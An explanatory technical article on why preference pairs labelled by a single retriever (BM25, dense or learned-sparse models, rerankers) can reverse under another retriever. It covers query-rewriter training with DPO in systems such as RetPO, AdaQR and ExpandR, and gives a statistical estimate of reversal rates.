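# Preference labels from a single scorer, and why they can reverse under another

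## Retrievers, preference pairs and reversals

Preference data are records that pair two candidate texts and mark one as better. Developers use them to train language models to produce the kind of output marked as better. People can label the pairs, but a model, called a scorer, does it faster. The scorer gives each candidate a number, and the software stores the candidate with the higher number as the preferred one. Some scorers are retrievers, which are search models that score documents against a query and rank them. Two retrievers can rank the same two candidates in opposite orders, so the stored preference can depend on which retriever the developers used.

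For example, a user might type "laptop hot when charging" into a manufacturer's help site, and a language model might propose two rewrites of the query. Rewrite A is a string of keywords, "laptop overheating charging battery adapter". Rewrite B is a full question, "Why does my notebook get warm while it is plugged in?" One page on the site answers the user. A retriever that matches words ranks that page 2nd for A and 10th for B, while a retriever that compares overall meaning ranks it 5th for A and 1st for B. (These ranks are invented.) If a rewrite's score is one divided by the rank of the right page, the word-matching retriever gives A 0.5 and B 0.1, so the training data will record A as the better rewrite. The meaning-based retriever gives A 0.2 and B 1.0, so the training data will record B instead.

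### How each kind of model produces a score

Lexical retrievers match words, and BM25 is the standard one. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive its score as a sum over the words $t$ of the query $q$:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q} w_t\cdot\frac{tf_t}{k_1\left((1-b)+b\,\frac{dl}{avdl}\right)+tf_t}$$

Here $tf_t$ is the number of times the word occurs in document $d$, $dl$ is the document's length, $avdl$ is the average length in the collection, and $w_t$ is a weight that is larger for rarer words. Values of 1.2 to 2 for the constant $k_1$ and 0.5 to 0.8 for $b$ usually work reasonably well. The fraction approaches 1 but never reaches it, so each repetition adds less than the one before. With $k_1=1.5$ and a document of average length, one occurrence adds 0.40 of the word's weight to the score, two add 0.57 and ten add 0.87. The term with $b$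 lowers the scores of long documents. With the same $k_1$ and $b=0.6$, one occurrence in a document of twice the average length adds only 0.29 of the weight. A query word that the document lacks adds nothing, even if the document contains many synonyms for it.

A dense retriever turns the query and each document into vectors (lists of numbers), then scores each document by how closely its vector matches the query's. BAAI's *bge-base-en-v1.5*, a popular open model, uses 768 numbers per text. Its contrastive training pulls a query's vector towards that of a matching passage and away from those of other passages. This can give "laptop" and "notebook" similar vectors even though they are spelled differently.

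Learned sparse retrievers sit in between, keeping the list of words but using a neural network to set the weights. The best known is SPLADE, which *Rescaling MLM-Head for Neural Sparse Retrieval* (Jang, Turner and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The network reads a text and, at every position, gives each word in its vocabulary a number for how well that word would fit there. SPLADE sets the negative numbers to zero, replaces each remaining number $a$ with $\log(1+a)$ to damp the large ones, and keeps each word's highest value across all positions. Most of the resulting weights are zero, but "notebook" may get some weight in a text about laptops even if the word never appears there. To score a document, SPLADE multiplies each word's weight in the query by its weight in the document and adds up the products.

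All of these retrievers can process documents before any query arrives, which makes them fast. A reranker reads the query and document together, which makes it more accurate but much slower, so engineers run it only on a retriever's top results. BAAI suggests retrieving 100 documents and reranking them to get the final three. *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (Farivar, 2025) describes a reranker called MonoT5, which receives both texts in one prompt ending in "Relevant:". Its score is the probability that the next word is "true" rather than "false".

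### Scales and signs

Retrievers' scores do not share a scale. *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery* (2026) describes BM25 and neural scorers as having "incompatible score spaces", since BM25 has no upper limit and the neural scorer in that system outputs values between 0 and 1. BAAI's earlier dense models gave nearly every pair of texts a score between 0.6 and 1. In *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, GiliGold reported a score of 0.79 from another dense model for the words "armadillo" and "read". Even two SPLADE models can differ in scale, because the size of their scores depends on the underlying network. Jang and colleagues found that some newer networks produced scores large enough to spoil training, and fixed this by scaling down the output weights.

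Engineers who want to combine retrievers therefore have to convert the scores first. *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval* (2022) compares the usual ways to do this. One is to rescale each retriever's scores to a common range before adding them. Another, reciprocal rank fusion, ignores the scores and uses only each document's position in the rankings.

The order of two documents can be compared across scorers. Suppose (invented numbers again) that BM25 gives document A 14.2 and document B 11.7, while a dense retriever gives them 0.71 and 0.78. The differences are +2.5 and −0.07. The larger difference doesn't mean that BM25's preference is stronger, but the signs can be compared, because any conversion that keeps higher scores higher leaves the sign of a difference unchanged. BM25 scores are only meant to rank documents. Robertson and Zaragoza derive BM25 by dropping every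 quantity that is the same for all documents under one query, since such quantities cannot affect the ranking.

The dropped quantities depend on the query, so BM25 scores for different queries, including two rewrites of the same query, are not comparable. A longer rewrite can score higher just because it has more words to match. In the laptop example, each rewrite was therefore scored by the rank of the right page, not by the raw score.

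Such rank-based measures need a gold label, which is a human relevance judgement or known correct answer that does not come from the retrievers being compared. Reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first relevant document. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top results, such as the top 100. nDCG@10 is the sum of the relevance grades of the top ten documents, with lower positions weighted less, divided by the same sum for the best possible ordering.

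### Pairs, margins and reversals

A preference pair is a prompt $x$ with two candidates, the chosen one $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$ (the letters stand for winner and loser). In the laptop example the prompt is the user's query and the candidates are rewrites; in other datasets they are documents or whole answers. The margin of a pair under a scorer $S$ is the chosen candidate's score minus the rejected candidate's score:

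$$m_S = S(x,y_w)-S(x,y_l)$$

Under the scorer that made the label, the margin is positive by construction. A reversal is a pair whose margin is positive under one scorer and negative under another. With rewrite A as the chosen candidate, the laptop pair has a margin of +0.4 under the word-matching retriever and −0.8 under the meaning-based one. The reversal rate is the share of pairs that reverse, among those on which neither scorer gives a tie. (Ties are not a technicality with rank-based scores, since two rewrites can easily leave the right page at the same rank.)

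*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) defines a closely related quantity, the probability that a model's scores agree with a reference ordering. The reference may be human annotators, a set of rules or another model. If it is the retriever that labelled the data, the second retriever's agreement is one minus the reversal rate, ignoring ties.

A reversal alone doesn't show which scorer is right. If the scorers disagree about two documents, a gold label can settle the question. If they disagree about two query rewrites, both are right, because A is the better query for the word-matching engine and B is the better query for the other. A label from one engine is therefore wrong for training a system that will use the other.

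Material is out-of-domain for a scorer when it is unlike the scorer's training data in topic, query style or kind of text. Retrievers are usually trained on MS MARCO, a set of over a million questions from the Bing search engine, and tested out-of-domain on BEIR, a group of test collections in fields such as science, finance and news. Doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the other. Jang and colleagues trained several SPLADE models on MS MARCO. A version built on RoBERTa, with its output weights halved, scored lower than the version built on BERT on MS MARCO (mean reciprocal rank 0.226 against 0.254) but higher on 13 BEIR collections (mean nDCG@10 0.386 against 0.370).

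### What the training loss keeps

Most methods that train on preference pairs rest on the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every candidate has a hidden quality $r$, and that the chance of one candidate beating another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that training with this model matches how often one candidate beats the other in the data, as closely as the model allows. With human annotators, that frequency partly reflects the strength of the preference, because people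 disagree on close calls. A retriever with fixed settings returns the same order every time, so the frequency is 1 whether the winner's score was much higher or differed only in the third decimal place.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains a language model on the pairs directly, without a separate model to estimate $r$. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

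$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log\sigma\big(g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big)\big],\qquad g(y)=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

$D$ is the dataset and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over its pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives to text $y$ after prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually a copy from before this training. The value $g(y)$ is above zero if the model in training gives the text a higher probability than the reference does, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets how sharply the preference probability responds to such changes. The loss falls when the chosen text gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference. (Both may lose probability in absolute terms, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*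 (2026) points out.)

The formula depends on the scorer only through which text is labelled $y_w$, so the size of the scores has no effect. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes this clear by putting the two candidates, A and B, in a fixed order and writing the loss for the pair as $-\log\sigma(Y\!d)$. Here $d$ is $g(\text{A})-g(\text{B})$, and $Y$ is +1 if the label favours A and −1 if it favours B. Ties aside, relabelling the dataset with another retriever flips $Y$ on every reversed pair and leaves the other pairs unchanged.

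The label also discards the size of the scorer's margin. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the weight that each pair carries in an update, which in this notation is $\sigma(-Y\!d)$. At the start of training the model equals the reference, so $d=0$ and every pair has weight ½, whether the scorer's margin was large or small. Reversing a label at that point produces an update of the same size in the opposite direction. Later, pairs that contradict what the model has learned from the rest of the data get more weight, 0.88 at $Y\!d=-2$ compared with 0.12 at $Y\!d=+2$.

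Some variants of DPO do use the strength of a preference. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests versions that use the score difference between the two answers. The method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts a probability in place of a yes-or-no label, and a reward model's scores can supply one through the Bradley–Terry formula. But if the dataset holds only yes-or-no labels, that method's loss reduces exactly to the ordinary DPO loss. Keeping the scores would not fully solve the problem either, because the retrievers score on different scales. Applying $\sigma$ directly to the two invented document margins from above turns BM25's +2.5 into a confident 0.92 and the dense retriever's 0.07 in the other direction into 0.52, barely above chance, mostly because the units differ.

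*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) uses "preference reversal" in another sense, to mean that DPO training itself can put responses in the wrong order, with no second scorer involved. In a synthetic test with three responses worth 1, 2 and 0, the trained model gave the best response the lowest probability, 0.21.

### Reversed pairs and reversed averages

Studies of retrievers mostly report averages over many queries, and an average gain can change sign even if no individual pair reverses. In *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026) sent the same rewritten queries to BM25, SPLADE and a BGE dense retriever. One of their methods has GPT-4.1 write an answer-like passage and appends it to the query. On 54 web-search queries, this raised BM25's average nDCG@10 from 0.480 to 0.675. BGE's average rose less, from 0.677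 to 0.714, and SPLADE's fell from 0.720 to 0.675. Bigdeli and colleagues write that gains "frequently diminish or reverse" on neural retrievers, but "reverse" there refers to averages like these. The averages don't show for how many of the 54 queries the original and rewritten versions changed order between retrievers.

Two queries are enough to see why. The table gives invented gains in nDCG@10 from rewriting each of them.

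| What happens to the average | Gains under retriever 1 | Gains under retriever 2 | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes sign | +0.3 and −0.1 (average +0.1) | +0.1 and −0.3 (average −0.1) | none |
| Stays the same | +0.3 and −0.1 (average +0.1) | −0.1 and +0.3 (average +0.1) | both |
| Shrinks | +0.3 and +0.1 (average +0.2) | +0.1 and +0.1 (average +0.1) | none |

For someone who builds preference pairs, the middle row is the worst case: every label flips, and the average gives no warning.

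## How one retriever's scores become preference pairs

Developers mostly use retriever-labelled pairs to train query rewriters, models that turn a user's words into a better search query. They sample several rewrites of each query from a language model, run a retriever on each one, and score each rewrite by its results. Then they pair rewrites whose scores differ and train on those pairs, usually with DPO. The systems differ mainly in how they compute the score.

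### RetPO: the rank of a known passage

*Ask Optimal Questions* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced RetPO for conversational search, where a question can depend on earlier turns. In one of the paper's conversations, about a Marilyn Manson album, the user asks "who was hole?", meaning the rock band that toured with Manson. RetPO's rewriter has to turn this into a query that makes sense on its own. RetPO turned retrieval results into preference pairs, whereas an earlier rewriter, CONQRR (2022), had used them as a reward in reinforcement learning.

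The pipeline starts by prompting GPT-4 for up to 25 rewrites of each question. Ten fill in the missing context, ten more do so after a planning step about what the user wants to know, and five add a guessed answer to the query. A retriever then returns 100 passages for each rewrite. Yoon and colleagues did this with BM25 and ANCE, a dense retriever trained on MS MARCO. Their two datasets, QReCC and TopiOCQA, record which passage answers each question, so a rewrite's score is that passage's rank in the results.

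BM25 ranks the right passage 3rd for the rewrite "Who was American rock band Hole?". The passage isn't in the top 100 for a longer rewrite that asks about the band's members and mentions the tour with Manson. A preference pair built from these two rewrites would mark the shorter one as chosen.

Two rewrites don't form a pair if the retriever gives the passage the same rank for both. The chosen rewrite must also bring the passage above 50th place, which excludes pairs where both rewrites do badly. Yoon and colleagues sampled at random from the remaining pairs. The label doesn't record the size of the gap, so ranks of 1 and 2 produce the same label as ranks of 1 and 90.

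The full collection holds 410,000 rewrites from 12,000 conversations. Yoon and colleagues used it to train the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, first to imitate the highest-ranked rewrites and then with DPO on the pairs. With BM25 on TopiOCQA, GPT-4's rewrites had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.185, while the smaller Llama 2 model reached 0.234 after the first stage and 0.283 after DPO. On QReCC it reached 0.500, compared with 0.398 for rewrites by human annotators.

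### AdaQR: the probability of a known answer

RetPO needs the right passage for every question, and many datasets don't record it. Even in QReCC, Yoon and colleagues had to leave out more than half of the 63,501 training turns for this reason. *Adaptive Query Rewriting* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdaQR, which needs only the answer given in the conversation. The idea is that a good rewrite retrieves passages that make the right answer easier to predict.

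The rewriter, based on Mistral-7B, first learns from about 4,000 example rewrites and then samples three new ones per question. For each rewrite $r$, the retriever returns five passages, $p_1$ to $p_5$. A pretrained Mistral-7B reads each passage together with the conversation $H$ and the original question $q$, and computes the log-probability of the known answer $a$. The reward for the rewrite is

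$$e(r)=\sum_{k=1}^{5}P_R(p_k\mid r)\,\log p(a\mid H,q,p_k)$$

A softmax function converts the retriever's scores for the five passages into the weights $P_R$, which are positive and add up to 1. Passages with higher scores get more weight. Mistral receives the original question, not the rewrite, so a rewrite can affect the reward only through the passages it retrieves. Zhang and colleagues call $e$ a marginal probability, though strictly it is a weighted average of log-probabilities. Two rewrites form a pair if their rewards differ by more than 0.1, so AdaQR drops near-ties as well as exact ties.

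The retriever affects this reward twice, by choosing the passages and by weighting them. The weighting alone can reverse a pair. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rewrite A retrieves two passages, which give the answer log-probabilities of −2 and −6. If the retriever scores the passages 14 and 12, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and A's reward is about −2.5. A second retriever might return the same passages in the same order but score them 0.80 and 0.78. The weights are then almost equal, and A's reward drops to about −4.0. If every passage retrieved by rewrite B gives the answer a log-probability of −3, switching from the first retriever to the second changes the preferred rewrite from A to B.

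Zhang and colleagues also ran their pipeline with RetPO's kind of label to see how much performance they lost by not having passage labels. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank in three of their tests.

| Test | Before DPO | DPO, known answer | DPO, known passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC, BM25 | 0.459 | 0.523 | 0.519 |
| TopiOCQA, ANCE | 0.334 | 0.381 | 0.375 |
| Doc2Dial, E5 (dense) | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.539 |

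The answer works as well as the passage in the first two tests. In the third, where the rewriter was trained on TopiOCQA and tested on a new dataset, the answer yields about a third less gain than the passage.

A simpler method, which treats the passage that shares the most words with the answer as the right one, did worse. In QReCC this guess is correct 82% of the time, because the answers closely follow the wording of the passages. TopiOCQA's answers are worded more freely, and training on the guesses there lowered the ANCE result from 0.334 to 0.290, below its level before DPO.

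### UFMG at TREC 2025: better or worse than the original query

TREC is a yearly evaluation of search systems organised by NIST, the US standards agency. One of its 2025 tasks was tip-of-the-tongue search, in which users describe something whose name they can't remember, such as a film, and the system has to find its Wikipedia page. *UFMG at TREC 2025* (Nader and Santos, 2025) describes an entry from the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil.

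The method uses the user's original query as a baseline. A rewrite is good if it moves the target page up in a dense retriever's ranking, bad if it moves the page down, and neither if the rank stays the same. Every good rewrite is paired with every bad one. Good rewrites are also paired with each other, and the one that ranks the page higher is preferred. Four good and six bad rewrites of one query therefore give 24 good–bad pairs, plus the pairs within the good group. Getting this many pairs from one query helps a lot when a task has few training queries.

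The baseline also depends on the retriever. A rewrite that ranks the target 20th counts as good if the original query ranked it 50th and bad if the original ranked it 10th. Two retrievers could therefore give the target the same rank for the rewrite and still put the rewrite in opposite groups.

Nader and Santos built a second set of pairs with a reranker, which scores each rewrite against every paragraph of the document and keeps the highest score. The original query's score is again the threshold between good and bad rewrites. They trained separate add-on weights for Llama 3.1 on each set, so the system writes one query for the retriever and another for the reranker. This is only worth doing if the two scorers often disagree. Nader and Santos could have counted the disagreements, but they don't report a count.

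Their DPO run had an nDCG@1000 of 0.246. Another run, which learned only from the best rewrite of each query and left the model's weights unchanged, scored 0.164, so the gap may come from the training method as much as from the pairs. Their best entry used GPT-5-nano to choose among three runs and scored 0.277, tenth of the 32 runs in the task. All their runs searched with the same retriever and reranker that had labelled the pairs, so the results don't show how well the rewriters would work with a different retriever or reranker.

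### What anchors the label

RetPO and the UFMG system use a known relevant document when labeling, and AdaQR uses a known answer. Some systems have no such outside reference and rely on the score alone.

RetPO and AdaQR are both from 2024 and use language models that are now several generations old. Later systems keep the basic recipe and mostly change the anchor or the way they measure against it. ExpandR, by Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ExpandR*, still uses a known document but never searches the collection to make a label. Llama 3 writes 32 short passages in response to a query, and each is a candidate for expanding it. Contriever, a dense retriever, then ranks the 32 candidates by their similarity to the known document $d^*$. It ranks them again by their similarity to an answer $y$, which Llama 3 wrote with the document in view. A candidate $c$ gets the reward

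$$R(c)=\frac{1}{\text{rank}(c;\,d^*)}+\frac{1}{\text{rank}(c;\,y)}$$

A candidate ranked first on one list and third on the other scores 1.33 (1 + 1/3), so it loses to a candidate ranked second and first, which scores 1.5 (1/2 + 1). Both lists depend on similarity as measured by Contriever. The training data covered 30,000 queries.

*References Indeed Matter?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces DualReform, a successor to RetPO for conversations without known reference passages. The retriever first searches with the answer from the conversation and the rewriter's clarified version of it. The passages it finds stand in for the reference passages, and the rest works much as in RetPO. The same retriever therefore picks the target and measures how well each rewrite finds it. If it picks a wrong passage, the labels will favour rewrites that find it. This seems to do little damage on average,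 since DualReform reached 96.9% to 99.1% of the retrieval accuracy possible with true reference passages.

*Aligning Web Query Generation with Ranking Objectives via Direct Preference Optimization* (Coelho, Martins and colleagues, 2025) labels preference pairs using only a reranker's scores. Its model reads a web page and writes a query that the page would answer, which gives training data for new retrievers. The model wrote five queries for each of 100,000 pages, and a reranker scored how well each query fitted its page. Two queries with different scores made a pair, and no step checked whether the scores were right.

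The training still helped. Coelho and colleagues generated 250,000 queries before DPO and another 250,000 after it, and trained a retriever on each set. On MS MARCO documents, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.164 to 0.263. As a partial check with a second scorer, a separate embedding model ranked the source page in its top 100 for 62% of the queries before DPO and 92% after, so training on the reranker's labels also improved results under another model. But the pages and the tests both came from web search, so out-of-domain use remains untested.

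Coelho and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 as the scorer, asking it to pick the best and worst of the five queries. With a million generated queries, GPT-3.5's labels led to a score of 0.380 and the reranker's to 0.373. The two scorers may still have disagreed on many pairs, because averages can be similar even when individual preferences are reversed.

| Anchor | Systems | What the scorer still decides |
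|---|---|---|
| Known relevant document | RetPO, UFMG, ExpandR | How high the document ranks, or how similar a candidate is to it |
| Known answer | AdaQR, DualReform | Which passages count, and in AdaQR how much |
| Score alone | The query generator of Coelho and colleagues | Everything |

A known document protects against one kind of mistake: the scorer can't reward a rewrite for finding a page that merely looks relevant. But it doesn't make the label independent of the retriever. For a query $q$ and a retriever that gives scores $S$, the rank of the known document is

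$$\text{rank}(q)=1+\text{the number of documents } d \text{ with } S(q,d)>S(q,d^*)$$

People supplied $d^*$, but the retriever supplied every score in the comparison, so another retriever can reverse the label, as in the laptop example.

Yoon and colleagues added the correct answer to each human-rewritten query from QReCC. Mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.400 to 0.924 under BM25, but only from 0.413 to 0.578 under ANCE, with the same known passages in both cases. Extra matching words raise scores far more under BM25, and the trained rewriters learned this. The rewriter trained on BM25's labels averaged 22 words per query, and 60% of its queries had more than one sentence, compared with 16 words and 28% for the one trained on ANCE's labels. Yoon and colleagues scored candidates with both retrievers, but they don't report how many pairs changed order.

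### Rewriters under a retriever they were not trained for

They did test each rewriter under both retrievers. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for rewriters trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset | Retriever in the test | Trained on BM25's labels | Trained on ANCE's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | BM25 | 0.500 | 0.444 |
| QReCC | ANCE | 0.433 | 0.440 |
| TopiOCQA | BM25 | 0.283 | 0.231 |
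| TopiOCQA | ANCE | 0.322 | 0.300 |

On QReCC, each retriever works best with the rewriter trained on its own labels, though ANCE's lead is tiny. On TopiOCQA, the rewriter trained on BM25's labels works better with both retrievers, even ANCE. Yoon and colleagues suggest that this is because BM25 favours rewrites that contain a guessed answer, and such answers may help ANCE as well. Labels from the other retriever were still useful. With BM25 on TopiOCQA, the rewriter trained on ANCE's labels scored 0.231, compared with 0.185 for GPT-4's own rewrites.

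Yao and colleagues ran a similar test on ExpandR. They trained Llama 3 on Contriever's labels and used its expansions with two other dense retrievers, AnchorDR and BGE. Compared with expansions from the untrained Llama 3, average nDCG@10 over 15 collections rose from 0.424 to 0.431 with AnchorDR and from 0.540 to 0.551 with BGE. *LLM-QE* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, reports a larger gain with Contriever itself, from 0.422 to 0.441. Scores fell with AnchorDR on one collection, TREC-COVID, but they also fell with Contriever on one, Touché-2020, so a single loss is weak evidence of a mismatch. Yao and colleagues didn't test a lexical retriever, where a larger change would be more likely.

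*LLM-QE* also hints at how a model can adapt too closely to its scorer. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only similarity to the known document, the expansions grew longer, and their BGE rankings were less similar to those of the original queries. Yao and colleagues conclude that the extra material misleads BGE while helping Contriever. The difference in rankings doesn't quite show this, because a useful expansion should also change the ranking.

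AdaQR's rewrites also worked with a retriever that wasn't used to label them. On Doc2Dial, the dense retriever Dragon had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.631 with these rewrites, compared with 0.530 for a version of Dragon fine-tuned for conversations and used without rewriting. But Zhang and colleagues didn't train a rewriter on Dragon's own labels, so we don't know how much better a rewriter trained on them would have done.

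### Why developers use a single scorer

Yoon and colleagues define the best query as the one that gives the best search result with a fixed retriever. Under that definition, the deployed retriever's labels are correct, and another retriever's labels only approximate them. Human writers can't easily replace either set of labels, because they try to write a clear question without seeing what the search engine returns for it. That is probably why their rewrites did worse on QReCC. Once the dataset has a known passage or answer, each automatic label takes only a few searches, plus some language-model time in AdaQR's case.

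Labelling with a second retriever takes relatively little extra work because the candidate rewrites already exist. GPT-4 was the expensive part of RetPO, and the budget for it limited Yoon and colleagues to half of TopiOCQA's training set. Rescoring all 410,000 rewrites would take one search each, plus a second index of the collection. AdaQR's version of these collections has about 50 million passages. At 768 numbers per passage and four bytes per number, a dense index would occupy roughly 150 gigabytes, which is inconvenient but manageable for most research groups.

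A single scorer is a sound choice when the finished system will use the same retriever with the same settings, and its users' queries resemble the training queries. It is riskier if the team expects to replace the retriever or combine it with another one. Such a team could keep only pairs whose scores differ by a large margin, or tell the rewriter which retriever it is writing for. The risk is greatest when a team publishes its pairs. If the files contain only the chosen and rejected texts, the next user can't tell whether the labels came from a retriever like their own.

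## Why two retrievers order the same pair differently

Replacing one retriever with another changes few preference labels when their scores rise and fall together, but many when the scores are only loosely related, even if neither retriever has an unusual bias. A simple statistical model estimates how many labels will change, and experiments with carefully matched texts show why retrievers score the same texts differently.

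### The chance that two scorers disagree

We compute the margin under both scorers for a large set of candidate pairs, with the two candidates in each pair placed in random order. We then divide each scorer's margins by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. The results, $m_1$ and $m_2$, both average zero because the order is random. We also assume that they are jointly normal, meaning that their joint distribution is a two-dimensional bell curve. Their correlation $r$ is 1 if they are always equal and 0 if they are unrelated.

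The margin under scorer 2 is then a fraction of the margin under scorer 1, plus noise:

$$m_2=r\,m_1+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;e$$

Here $e$ is a standard normal variable (average 0, standard deviation 1) that has nothing to do with $m_1$. Now draw each pair as a point, with $m_1$ on the horizontal axis and $e$ on the vertical axis. The points form a round cloud, and every direction from the centre is equally likely. Scorer 1's margin changes sign at the vertical axis. Scorer 2's margin changes sign at another line through the centre, tilted away from the vertical by the angle $\theta$ whose cosine is $r$. The scorers disagree about the points between the two lines. These points fill two opposite wedges of angle $\theta$, out of a full circle of $2\pi$, so

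$$P(\text{reversal})=\frac{2\theta}{2\pi}=\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

This gives a reversal rate of 20% at a correlation of 0.8, 33% at 0.5 and 44% at 0.2. Even at 0.95 it is 10%, because many pairs are so close that a little noise changes their order.

The formula is another form of Greiner's equality, named after a 1909 paper by Richard Greiner. Under this equality, Kendall's $\tau$ equals $(2/\pi)\arcsin r$ for jointly normal scores. Kendall's $\tau$ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the reversal rate is therefore $(1-\tau)/2$, whether or not the scores are normal. For example, if two retrievers' rankings have a $\tau$ of 0.6, 20% of the pairs reverse.

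### Wide margins and extreme candidates

Developers often drop pairs with small margins, as AdaQR does. How much this helps depends on the correlation. If scorer 1 gives a pair a margin of $m$, scorer 2's margin is normal with average $rm$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The chance that it is negative is

$$P(\text{reversal}\mid m)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-rm}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. At a margin of 1, which is wider than about two thirds of all margins, the chance of a reversal is 9% if the correlation is 0.8 but 42% if it is 0.2. A wide margin therefore protects a label only while the two scorers still largely agree.

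Another common practice is to sample several candidates and keep only the best and worst. Coelho and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to choose pairs this way for their query generator. With five candidates, the best and worst are on average 1.6 standard deviations apart under scorer 1, compared with 0.8 for two random candidates. The table shows how often these pairs reverse, assuming that the candidates' scores are independent draws from the same normal distribution.

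| Correlation | All pairs | Margin of 1 | Margin of 2 | Best and worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 9% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 12% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 42% | 34% | 37% |

Choosing the extremes removes four fifths of the reversals at a correlation of 0.8, but only about a sixth at 0.2, where even the best and worst of 25 candidates would reverse 29% of the time. The stored margins look equally wide in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. Scorer 2's average margin on the selected pairs is $r$ times scorer 1's, so at a correlation of 0.2 it is about 0.3, compared with 1.6 for scorer 1.

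### A feature that one scorer rewards and the other penalises

Noise alone can't push the reversal rate above 50%. That takes a feature of the text, such as length, which raises one scorer's number and lowers the other's. Suppose both scorers reward the same underlying quality $q$, but scorer 1 adds a feature $f$ and scorer 2 subtracts it. The margins, before standardising, are then $q+f$ and $q-f$. If $q$ and $f$ are independent, with variances $V_q$ and $V_f$, the correlation is

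$$r=\frac{V_q-V_f}{V_q+V_f}$$

When the feature's variance is one ninth of quality's, the correlation is still 0.8. When the variances are equal, the correlation is 0 and half the pairs reverse. When the feature's variance is one and a half times quality's, the correlation is −0.2 and 56% reverse. In that last case, pairs with wide margins reverse more often, because the margins come mostly from the feature. Picking the best and worst of five candidates raises the reversal rate from 56% to 63%.

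The reversal rate can also exceed one half when the correlation is positive, if every pair contains the same contrast. For example, a dataset might always pair a string of keywords with a full question, and the keywords might lead by one standard deviation on average under scorer 1 and trail by one under scorer 2. About 69% of the pairs would then reverse, even if the remaining variation had a correlation of 0.5. This breaks the assumption that the margins average zero. Randomising the order of the candidates doesn't solve the problem, because the margins then no longer follow a single bell curve.

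The other assumptions can fail too. For example, reciprocal ranks don't follow a bell curve. The correlation also has to be measured on pairs like those in the dataset. Over a whole collection, two retrievers may agree well because both score relevant pages above unrelated ones. Two rewrites of one query differ much less, so the correlation between the retrievers' margins is probably lower.

The experiments below don't report this correlation. Most change one feature of a document and record which version scores higher. A bias in one retriever makes reversal more likely only if the other retriever lacks that bias or has the opposite one. The experiments also mostly compare documents for a fixed query. A pair of rewrites consists of two queries compared on the same known page, so a document bias affects the pair only by changing where that page ranks.

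### Exact words and meaning

BM25 ignores synonyms, but dense retrievers also favour exact words, so the two can agree even when one document repeats the query's words and the other paraphrases them. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, tested this preference with pairs of documents that state the same fact and differ in one respect. In one pair, for the query "When was Seyhun born?", the architect is "Seyhun" in one document and "Houshang Seyhoun" in the other.

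They ran 250 such queries and computed a t-statistic, the average margin divided by its standard error. A positive value means the exact name scores higher on average, and a value above about 2 is statistically significant. With the short name in the query, the t-statistic was 14.4 for a version of Contriever trained on MS MARCO and 16.6 for Dragon+, another dense retriever. With the long name, it was 21.0 for both.

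A t-statistic grows with the number of pairs, so it doesn't directly give the share of pairs that favour the exact name. Dividing 14.4 and 16.6 by the square root of 250, the number of pairs, gives average margins of 0.91 and 1.05 standard deviations. If the margins are roughly normal, the exact name wins in about 82% of pairs under Contriever and 85% under Dragon+. Both retrievers are therefore biased towards the exact name, but they could still order a little over a quarter of the pairs differently if their margins otherwise vary independently. Fayyaz and colleagues don't report how many pairs changed order.

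BM25 wasn't tested on these pairs either, but its formula has the same tendency. A lexical and a dense retriever are therefore more likely to order a pair differently when one text has the exact words and the other has a different advantage, such as a better explanation in different words. In the dense retriever's score, the better explanation can outweigh the missing words, but BM25 doesn't measure how good an explanation is.

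In another experiment in the same work, the score differences for two retrievers did have opposite signs. The documents in each pair differed only in their first sentence, which either answered the query or discussed the same subject without answering it. For "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", one version names the French town of Gonesse, and the other only describes where Leonessa is. Dragon+ gave higher scores on average to documents with the answer, but the original Contriever, which was not trained on MS MARCO, gave higher scores to documents without the answer.

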